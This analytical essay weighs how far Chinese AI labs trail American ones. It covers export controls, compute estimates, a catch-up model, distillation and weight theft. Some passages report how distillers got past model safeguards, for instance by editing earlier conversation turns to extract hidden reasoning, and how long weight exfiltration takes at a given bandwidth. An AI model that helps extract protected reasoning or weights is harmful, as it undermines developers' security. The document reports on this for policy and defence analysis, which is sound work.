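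Printing capacity may not limit Huawei for long. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, in what it calls a conservative estimate. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's AI chips, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year. A breakthrough in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would therefore raise output quickly. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic than Epoch about such a breakthrough, placing Chinese HBM one generation behind the leaders rather than two. In Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 14 to 20 times what it makes now. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

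China also has plenty of electricity, as supporters of the controls concede, including McGuire and Feith, of the Hudson Institute. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to use. Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by wiring more of them together, 384 in a system it already ships and 8,192 in the next, which raises the power bill.

However, China isn't short of electricity. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. If Huawei's chips needed three times as much power for the same work, its entire 2026 output would draw under four gigawatts, around a thousandth of China's generating capacity. China's electricity advantage would matter more if American companies had more chips than they could power.

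### How large the deficit is

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch's more recent estimate for 2026 is about the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic's figures match McGuire's aggressive case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic's commercial interest in tighter export controls gave it a reason to choose the lower figures, but it used the higher ones.

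Anthropic also says that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. It attributes this figure to "one study" that it does not name in the text, so the assumptions are hard to check.

Other estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 11. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six. The AI Futures Project puts China at 15% and the rest of the world outside the United States at 10%, which leaves the United States with 75%, a ratio of five. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. An earlier IFP estimate was 31. The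 low ratios cover all the capacity each country has, including what China acquired in earlier years, while the high ones cover only new chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* has the smallest ratio, three to one, but it compares the number of chips, so a weak Chinese chip counts the same as a powerful American one.

Ownership figures also miss rented chips. If Alibaba trains a model on servers that a Malaysian company owns, the servers don't count as Chinese. I expect the true ratio to be nearer the low end for the compute that Chinese labs could use in most of 2026.

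### What the November rule changes

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes much of the rental route, at least on paper. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so renting through a subsidiary in Singapore doesn't avoid the requirement. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

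China's access to computing power depends heavily on what counts as "significant", how many licences BIS grants, and whether it can spot a Chinese customer behind an intermediary. Some chips are smuggled despite bans on selling them, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in one place for months, which is harder to hide than a container of servers.

Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Moonshot model is five months behind American models on release, as K3 was, doubling the interval from six months to twelve would increase the average lag of the company's best model from eight months to eleven. The maximum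 lag, just before each new release, would increase from eleven months to seventeen. Less compute would probably make each new model weaker too, but other Chinese labs would release models in the meantime.

Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. That would be little change, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was already nine months behind on Epoch's index when it came out in April.

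### Training one model and running many copies

A country with a fraction of America's compute can still train a model as large as America's, because a training run uses only part of the total. RAND says Chinese labs stay competitive because they can put enough chips into a few high-priority projects. By McGuire's figures, the largest operating data centre in late 2025, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. On paper, Huawei's 2026 chip output equals about three times that. CSIS considers China's ability to concentrate its compute more important than the national totals.

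Labs need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. They test many ideas on smaller models before they train a large one, and most of the ideas fail. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage therefore turns into an advantage in algorithms. A follower needs less compute for experiments if it can learn which ideas worked, because it doesn't have to repeat the failures. If it can't, a lab with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth of the experiments.

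The national total matters most for running the finished model. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill fifteen of Huawei's newest HBM chips, eleven of their predecessors, or five Nvidia B300s. All the HBM chips Huawei makes in 2026 could hold about 60,000 copies of K3. Nvidia's output for the year could hold about 1.2 million if every chip had a B300's memory. One copy can serve many users at once, and copies on Nvidia chips would run faster.

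If the first AGI needed about as much memory as K3, China could have one but could run only a twentieth as many copies on its new chips as the United States could. Chinese companies already have to ration computing power. In November 2026, DeepSeek cut off long conversations and capped daily use for people who don't pay in order to save it, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026).

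### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The political scientist Jeff Ding, whose ChinAI newsletter published *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, warns that export controls may push China to develop its own high-end chips sooner and to build supply chains that later controls can't restrict. He thinks these risks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to change the balance of power.

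It's hard to know what China would have done without the controls, but it was already trying to become self-sufficient. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched Made in China 2025 and its national chip fund years before the controls. China also hasn't always wanted American chips. Its regulators banned imports of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, ostensibly to help domestic suppliers, though McGuire thinks it was a bargaining tactic. IFP argues that selling China more chips would do little to slow Huawei, because Chinese demand exceeds what Huawei can make and the state will keep steering buyers towards it.

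Some evidence supports Ding. Scarcity gives Chinese labs a reason to write software for Huawei's chips and report faults, and Epoch thinks this could eventually make the chips much better. China is also investing in techniques that the controls mostly don't cover. One is hybrid bonding, which stacks dies by joining them face to face. At Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030.

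The controls probably deny China far more compute this decade than they add, but Ding could be right about the years after 2030. So the objection is fairly weak if AGI arrives in the next few years and much stronger if it arrives in the late 2030s.

### From a deficit to a lag

A shortage of compute delays a follower, and a simple model gives a rough idea of by how much. Suppose that the leader trains a model with an amount of compute *C*, which is *R* times what the follower has. Better algorithms divide the compute needed for that same capability by *c* each year, and the follower's supply grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the follower needs *C* / *c*^*t* and has (*C* / *R*) × *g*^*t*. These are equal when (*cg*)^*t* = *R*, so

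lag in years = ln *R* / (ln *c* + ln *g*).

With *R* = 11, *c* = 3 and *g* = 2.5, the lag is 1.19 years, or about 14 months.

Epoch's forecasts suggest lower values of *g*, at least for Huawei. Its output would grow by a factor of only about 1.1 a year through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone in 2028, and by about 2 a year through 2030 in the optimistic case. There is no equally recent estimate for *c*. A value of 3 is a common rule of thumb from before AI systems did much of the research, so the table also includes 6. An *R* of 26 is the ratio of Nvidia's 2026 output to Huawei's.

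| Yearly growth of the follower's compute | Lag in months: *R* = 11, *c* = 3 | *R* = 11, *c* = 6 | *R* = 26, *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 22 |
| 1.1 | 24 | 15 | 33 |

All of these lags are longer than the five to nine months by which Chinese models trailed in 2026. With *c* = 3 and *g* = 2.5, the formula gives an *R* of only about 3 for a seven-month lag. Chinese labs presumably made up the difference by renting chips, concentrating their own on a few models, and distilling American models.

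*R* also depends on policy. With the original values of *c* and *g*, IFP's ratios for a year with no exports or smuggling imply a lag of 18 to 23 months. IFP thought that unlimited H200 sales would reduce the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, which implies a lag of 1 to 11 months.

Analysts disagree about how much of China's present compute deficit comes from the export controls. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. Together, these differences mean that American companies buy 6.4 times as much compute and China lags by 11 months. The higher price accounts for less than three of those months, so on this view China would still be well behind if the controls disappeared. McGuire finds that American cloud companies outspend Chinese ones on data centres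 by seven to one, but thinks the Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get the chips. If that's right, most of the 11 months is due to the controls.

The formula assumes that the follower gets each algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader does. If improvements reach the follower six months late, the lag grows from 14 months to nearly 18. If some never arrive, the follower has to find its own with far fewer chips for experiments, and the formula no longer gives an upper limit on the lag.

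## How know-how passes from American to Chinese labs

How soon an American improvement reaches a Chinese lab depends on the route it takes. If the inventors publish it, everyone has it the same day. If they don't, a Chinese lab can work it out from hints, train on the answers of a model that uses it, hire someone who knows it, or steal it.

### Published methods and public results

American labs used to publish most of their best ideas. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in an open paper. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture and training method. Papers from universities and less secretive companies still reach China at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claims that each country quickly picks up or steals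 most of the other's advances in training methods.

A lab that publishes no methods still shows its rivals what is possible. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It kept the training method secret, but it published charts showing that scores rose with more training and more thinking time. Ten weeks later DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek and Moonshot released papers explaining how they had trained models of this kind.

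Chinese researchers could see from the charts that the approach was worth pursuing even if their first attempts failed. But o1 was also fairly cheap to imitate. DeepSeek already had a suitable base model, and it reported that turning that model into R1 cost $294,000. An advance that needed ten times as much compute would have taken longer to copy, even if OpenAI had shown just as clearly that it worked. The only way to stop Chinese labs from learning this way is to hide the results, which companies that sell AI want customers to see.

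### Open-weight models

An open-weight model saves a trailing lab more work than a paper does, because the lab can run, study and build on it immediately. In 2023 the Beijing start-up 01.AI used the architecture of Meta's Llama for its own models. American companies now keep their best models closed, so Chinese labs can learn less from the open ones. Blocking the release of American open-weight models would probably slow China very little, and American industry opposes it. Froman reports that in the summer of 2026 twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models.

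Open weights matter more for spreading know-how within China. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on nearly the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, which DeepSeek had published about six months earlier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models, so a technique that one of them acquires and publishes can soon spread to all of them. This may be changing, since Anthropic says Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary.

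### How distillation works

In distillation, the follower sends prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to write the same answers. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −(1/*T*) × the sum over *t* of log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens),

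where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the teacher's answer, *T* is the length of the answer, and *p* is the probability that the student gives to that token. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the sum, and one to which it gave a 50% chance adds 0.7. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, including on prompts that neither has seen before.

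The teacher model's answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, but its reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and show every step. The reasoning is therefore much better training material than the answer alone, which is why American labs hide or summarise it and Chinese labs try to extract it.

A model can learn to fix bugs by training on transcripts of Claude fixing similar ones. The transcripts don't show how Anthropic chose the practice tasks, graded the attempts or ruled out the training methods that failed. The lab that copies Claude this way doesn't learn how to produce a better model, so it has to collect new transcripts when the next Claude is released. A former ByteDance researcher, cited by Anthropic, said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. This saves money but gives the labs less practice at work they would have to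 do if they could no longer get the transcripts.

Distillers also use American models to write practice tasks and grade answers for reinforcement learning. The student model then improves by trial and error, so it can in principle overtake its teacher.

Chinese labs also use American models as research assistants. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes Alibaba using Claude to build training environments and study model architectures, and SenseTime using it to launch and monitor training runs. This does transfer some research ability, but only while the labs have access. Using models this way could become much more valuable than distillation once they can do most of the research.

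### The accusations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese users go through intermediaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, and said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

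The numbers that Anthropic published in September were far larger. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
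| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

An exchange doesn't necessarily produce a new training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

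The totals are large for fine-tuning but small compared with the text used to train a base model. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2's base model on 15.5 trillion, about fifty times as many. McGuire likewise told Froman that distillation lets Chinese companies skip part of the training process but not all of it.

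OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts since early July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators had manipulated the models without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI blamed Moonshot.

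The White House complained of "industrial scale" distillation in April. In July it accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's model to develop Kimi K3, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). The government's most detailed charges are in a September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name six companies, call distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and think Beijing probably knew about it.

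The agencies were careless with dates, however. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may have meant later updates to those models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after the stated period.

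The claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 could be true, but the timing limits how much that data could have contributed. Fable 5 reached the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and American export controls shut off access to it for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but it could hardly have trained a model of 2.8 trillion parameters around them.

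### The Chinese replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges on 9 September as having no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Beijing had earlier called American threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

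DeepSeek gave a more specific answer when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web. Such text could also explain why K3 often identifies itself as Claude, which weakens one of McGuire's arguments. But McGuire also points to similarities between K3's writing and Fable's.

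The scale of distillation seems well established, although OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the evidence and compete with the companies they accuse. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that both pushed hard for the government's investigation. But all three leading American labs have reported large-scale distillation, and Anthropic says it matched account data to named researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

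It is far less clear how much Chinese progress distillation explains. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but it gives no figures. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) argues that the gap between K3 and the best American models is too narrow for distillation alone to explain. But distillation could narrow the gap in test scores more than the gap in underlying ability. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, made this point to DW by comparing distillation to schools that teach pupils to pass tests. Neaher still credits K3's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources.

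### The 2026 crackdown

Blocking accounts has not worked well. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market that supplies foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake identities, and sometimes recruits people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Its customers include students and programmers as well as AI labs, and some pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Resellers charge so little partly because they also sell logs of their customers' conversations to Chinese model developers, who can then train on Claude's answers without accessing Claude themselves.

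In June, Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic later put the total for May to July at 151 million, which implies more than two million a day after 5 June. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic or Anthropic had missed much of it at first.

The US government was slow to punish anyone. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune in June that export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation, and the administration put off blacklisting more than a hundred Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Uren concluded that the government could do little short of cutting everyone off from the models, as the brief export controls on Fable and Mythos had effectively done.

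Changes to the models themselves seem to have had more effect. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 Anthropic has stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the hidden reasoning. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's model, which they judged less well protected. So what Chinese labs can get depends largely on the American lab with the weakest safeguards, and labs have to protect their old models as well as their new ones.

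An unnamed source told The Business Times that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The new limits on overseas compute could push the release into 2027. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says GLM-5.4 performs like models three or four times its size. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the Chinese industry as under pressure from both Washington and the American labs.

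One late model and an anonymous explanation are weak evidence, and large training runs are often delayed for other reasons. Moonshot still released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, although the company may have used data it collected before the safeguards improved. If the safeguards hold, the effect should be clearer in the models that Chinese labs train in 2027. Chip controls may add to the effect, since Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips.

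### People who change jobs

Researchers know things that papers and transcripts leave out, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong. They take this knowledge with them when they move. In early 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, to lead basic research on its models, and later that year Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

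It is hard to tell how much know-how researchers took with them when they left American labs for Chinese ones. Anyone who leaves a lab stops learning its secrets, and the ones they know soon lose value because the field changes every few months. Most of the leading American labs are based in California, which bars employers from enforcing non-compete agreements. Tighter visa rules could backfire, because many of the Chinese researchers they kept out of American labs would work for Chinese labs instead.

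### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese start-ups. The files could have helped a company build a computing cluster, but they did not contain a finished model.

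Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be much more damaging. Claude Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they would take up 5 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about eleven hours. A thief with suitable chips and software ready could be running the model within days, reducing its lag from months to almost nothing.

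One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the lab's network. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take 46 days, which would give the lab's security team much longer to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

The thief would start falling behind again as soon as the American lab trained something better. Weights reveal a model's architecture and allow fine-tuning. They also allow more exact distillation, since the thief can see the probability of every possible token. But they don't contain the training data, the practice tasks or the records of failed experiments, and a thief with few chips couldn't train a successor of the same size or run many copies. A spy who could reach the weights might also be able to take some of those records, which would ease the shortage of know-how but not of chips. The thief's position would be very different if the stolen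 model could do AI research on its own.

None of the American accusations described above alleges that a Chinese lab has stolen a frontier model's weights, but public assessments suggest that the labs couldn't stop a determined state from doing so. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a lab and defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought that reaching that level would take far more investment over several years. When Anthropic raised its own security standard in May 2025, it said explicitly that the new standard did not cover state programmes that target the company with new techniques or recruited insiders.

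Both assessments predate the 2026 models, and outsiders can't easily tell what has improved since. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how they secure unreleased weights. Astral Codex Ten calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity rule, but a lab can comply without being able to stop a foreign government from stealing its weights.

### What Chinese labs have invented

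If Chinese labs depended entirely on American ideas, closing these routes would stop them. They clearly don't. DeepSeek has published several methods that other developers now use, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning it introduced in February 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that do better than the group's average. For answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the strength of the push is

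*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of four answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, GRPO scores the correct ones +1 and the wrong ones −1. The usual method before GRPO estimated the expected reward with a second network, often as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need one, which saves a lot of memory.

Chinese labs have done work that could not have come from Claude's transcripts alone. In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about text it has already processed. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model needed 93% less memory for this data than its previous model. Moonshot modified Muon, a training algorithm first developed by the American researcher Keller Jordan, to keep very large training runs stable. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0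 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul.

The workforce behind these methods is large and mostly home-grown. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where AI researchers study and work, found that 47% of top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. It also found that 28% of top researchers worked in China, compared with 42% in the United States. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's authors had never studied or worked outside China.

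Most of these inventions achieve the same capability with less computing power or memory, which is what a lab short of chips would look for. OpenAI moved to long reasoning first, and Chinese labs followed. Chinese labs have shown that they can work out how an American result was achieved and reproduce it at lower cost, but they have had less chance to show how quickly they would find the next big advance without an example to follow. Cutting diffusion would therefore slow them less than the distillation figures suggest, but probably more than the Chinese government would admit.

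Anthropic thinks that closing the chip loopholes and the distillation route could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It doesn't say how much of that lead would come from stopping distillation. That may well be the smaller part, given how much compute Chinese labs would lose if the chip loopholes were closed.

### Will know-how spread as fast at the AGI threshold?

From 2023 to 2026, Chinese labs could usually use a new American model soon after its developer finished it, but this is becoming less common. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5, and Froman noted that by the summer of 2026 the leading American companies were holding back their strongest models. Nobody outside a lab can distil a model that only the lab's staff can use. If the first lab with AGI kept it in-house for a year, a Chinese lab that relied on distillation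 and needed five weeks to train on the model's answers would be at least thirteen months behind.

Holding a model back for a year would be expensive. American labs need revenue to pay for their data centres, and each risks losing customers to the others. If they sold access to an AGI, a Chinese lab that got through the identity checks could ask it to design experiments and write training code, which would transfer know-how much faster than training on its answers. Safeguards would have to block that use without making the product much less useful to everyone else doing AI research.

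Keeping the model in-house also wouldn't keep its existence secret for long. Hundreds of employees would know about it, and everyone else would infer it from a sudden run of discoveries. As Gwern argues, knowing that the model existed would spur China on. But Chinese labs might have neither the recipe nor a model to copy, which would make them more tempted to steal the weights.

Secrecy therefore makes past lags a less reliable guide to how far behind China would be at AGI. If American labs restrict access and keep their weights safe, China could take considerably longer to catch up than the six to nine months it lagged in 2026. But if a spy gets the weights, China could have the same model within days.

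## A model of catching up, with automated AI research

How much longer China would take if less American know-how reached it depends on how much of its progress comes from copying in the first place. Li Gan, the economist whose two-milestone scenario appeared earlier, has a model that connects the two. In it, a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds *a* units of capability a month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap *G* between it and the leader:

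follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*.

A follower gains less through diffusion as it catches up, because it has less left to copy. If δ is 10%, a follower that is 20 points behind gains 2 points a month this way, and one that is 5 points behind gains half a point.

Gan is mainly interested in agreements to pause AI development, so the paper concentrates on a leader that stops, whereas the inevitability argument assumes one that keeps going. But the stopped leader is the simpler case, and Gan uses it to estimate δ.

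### After the leader stops

Suppose that the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀. From then on, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*).

The solution of this equation is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

The follower draws level when *G* reaches zero, which happens when e^(δ*t*) = 1 + δ*G*₀/*a*. The catch-up time is therefore

*T*\* = ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*) / δ.

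This is always longer than the raw lead, the number of months of progress between the two when the leader halts. To see why, suppose a unit is one month of the leader's progress, and a follower six units behind has been keeping pace by discovering 0.2 units a month and copying 0.8. Then δ is 0.8/6, or 13.3%. When the leader stops, the follower closes the first unit of the gap in just over a month. The last unit takes nearly four months, because there is little left to copy and most of the progress has to come from the follower's own, slower research. Closing the whole gap takes ln(5)/0.133, or about twelve months.

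The six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It estimated that the United States led by about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan takes the middle of the four-to-eight-month range and calculates how much diffusion would make both estimates true. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, δ is 10.6% a month, which gives the initial diffusion share of 81% mentioned earlier.

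Halving δ in the full model lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 to 14.9 months, because the follower still closes the remaining gap through its own research, helped by its growing compute.

### A leader that keeps going

If the leader carries on at a steady speed *v*, the gap grows by *v* a month and shrinks by the follower's speed:

d*G*/d*t* = *v* − *a* − δ*G*.

Gan shows that the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ. A wider gap shrinks because the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and a narrower one grows for the opposite reason. If the follower's own research is faster than the leader's, the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

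Gan leaves this result in units of capability. The conversion into months isn't in the paper, but it takes only one step, which is to divide the gap by the leader's speed:

lag = (1 − *a*/*v*) / δ.

Since *a* can't be negative, the lag can't settle above 1/δ. That ceiling is 9.4 months with δ at 10.6%, and about 19 months with δ half as large. It doesn't depend on the leader's speed, and it holds even if the follower does no research of its own. Once the gap has settled, the follower retraces the leader's path at the leader's speed, so the backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal. With δ at 10.6%, a Chinese lab would therefore reach AGI within 9.4 months of an American lab, provided the American lab kept advancing.

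This is about as close as the inevitability argument comes to a proof. Oddly, it also implies that the follower would reach AGI later if the leader stopped there. A follower six months behind a leader that keeps going will reach AGI six months after it, but if the leader stopped at AGI, Gan's follower would take about a year or a little less. This is because a leader that keeps going always leaves something new to copy. A related argument for slowing down, from the AI Futures Project, is that it would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to distil and worse American algorithms to steal.

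The model's results all depend on δ, which nobody has measured. The lead and the catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The table keeps the catch-up time at a year and varies the lead across the Project's range. The diffusion shares are Gan's, from the simple version of the model, in which speeds are steady. The last two columns are derived from those shares.

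| Raw lead (months) | Follower's progress that comes from diffusion | δ a month | Ceiling on the lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 23.5% | 4.3 |
| 6 | 80% | 13.3% | 7.5 |
| 8 | 58% | 7.3% | 13.7 |

A disagreement of a few months about the present lead therefore changes the ceiling by a factor of three.

### When the leader speeds up

Automated AI research should make the leader faster over time. Suppose that its speed grows at a continuous rate *k* a month and that the follower's own research is negligible. This is another extension of Gan's model, not a result in the paper. The gap now settles at a fixed multiple of the leader's current speed, *v*/(*k* + δ). Over the last *L* months the leader has advanced by *v*(1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k*. The lag is the value of *L* that makes these two equal:

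lag = ln(1 + *k*/δ) / *k*.

| Leader's speed doubles every | *k* | Lag at δ = 10.6% | Lag at δ = 5.3% | Lag at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 9.4 months | 18.8 | 50 |
| 14 months | 0.05 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 25 |
| 7 months | 0.1 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 18 |
| 3.5 months | 0.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 12 |

Acceleration shortens the lag measured in months. The leader has made much of its progress recently, so even a follower that is far behind in capability has reached the level the leader was at a short time ago. But the gap in capability grows at the same rate as the leader's speed. In the bottom row, the lag stays at 5.3 months while the gap doubles every three and a half months.

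The same thing happens in Gan's full model, where the follower also does some research of its own. The takeoff in that model is the eighteen months between the two milestones. When the equations are solved numerically with Gan's parameters and both countries at full speed, the lag falls from six months to about five, while the gap grows from 0.06 to about 0.64 on a scale where the whole takeoff is 1. By Gan's own figures, a leader that stopped at any point on this path would stay ahead for almost ten months.

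So an analyst who says China is only five months behind and one who says America's advantage has never been larger could both be right. Froman's question about what six months could change has a different answer in this world, because a six-month lead would mean a much larger gap between what the two countries' systems can do.

None of these limits holds if δ is close to zero. Gan calculates that a follower that learned nothing from the leader would need half the leader's compute just to stay six months behind. Most estimates put China's compute at a fifth of America's or less. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with an eleventh of the leader's compute would do research at 30% of the leader's pace. Without diffusion, it would fall about eight months further behind each year, even if the leader never accelerated.

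### Weak points in the model

The most doubtful assumption is that δ stays constant. Diffusion should slow as American labs restrict access to their models, and it could slow most at AGI, just when the inevitability argument depends on a constant δ. Even then, the lag would take time to grow. If all diffusion stopped when the follower was six months behind, the follower couldn't be eighteen months behind until a year later. If a takeoff lasts only eighteen months, stopping diffusion halfway through may be too late to create a long lead, measured in time, though it could still widen the gap in capability a great deal.

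Theft has no such limit, because it can bring the lag close to zero at once. The AI Futures Project thinks security is so weak that racing to superhuman AI could let China get it immediately after American companies do. It suggests that slowing down while improving security might give the United States a larger lead.

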